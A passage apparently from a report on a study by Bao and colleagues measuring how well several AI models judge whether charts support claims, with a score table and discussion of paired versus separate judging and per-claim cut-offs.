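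| Model | Macro-F1, one item at a time | Both versions judged correctly | Choosing which version supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.3 | 74.4% | 97.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.5 | 70.2% | not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.5 | 69.9% | 97.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.9 | 67.6% | 92.9% |
| o4-mini | 82.9 | 68.2% | 85.2% |

Fable 5 nearly always identified which version supported the claim when it saw both together, but it judged both correctly in only three-quarters of cases when it saw them separately. Seeing them together makes the task easier because the model can focus on where they differ.

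In a further test, Bao and colleagues combined three models' scores for how well each item supported its claim, with every item judged separately. Both labels were correct in 71.9% of the pairs of items that shared a claim. When the researchers instead compared the scores within each pair and labelled the higher-scoring item as supported, the figure rose to about 94%. The scores thus usually ranked the two items correctly, even when both had received the same label. Moving the cut-off between "supported" and "refuted" for all claims at once gained only half a point, so the right cut-off seems to differ from claim to claim. A verifier in ordinary use has no altered copy to compare with, so the results for items judged separately are the better guide to its reliability.

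Bao and colleagues argue that most of the remaining errors don't come from flaws in the models. The organisers confirmed that a few labels were wrong. The researchers also consider some alterations undetectable, such as swapping two names in a chart's legend, because the altered chart is consistent with itself. But a verifier only has to detect that the chart no longer agrees with the claim. After the matching, the combined models were right on 88.9% of the legend swaps, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, so most of these changes were detectable.
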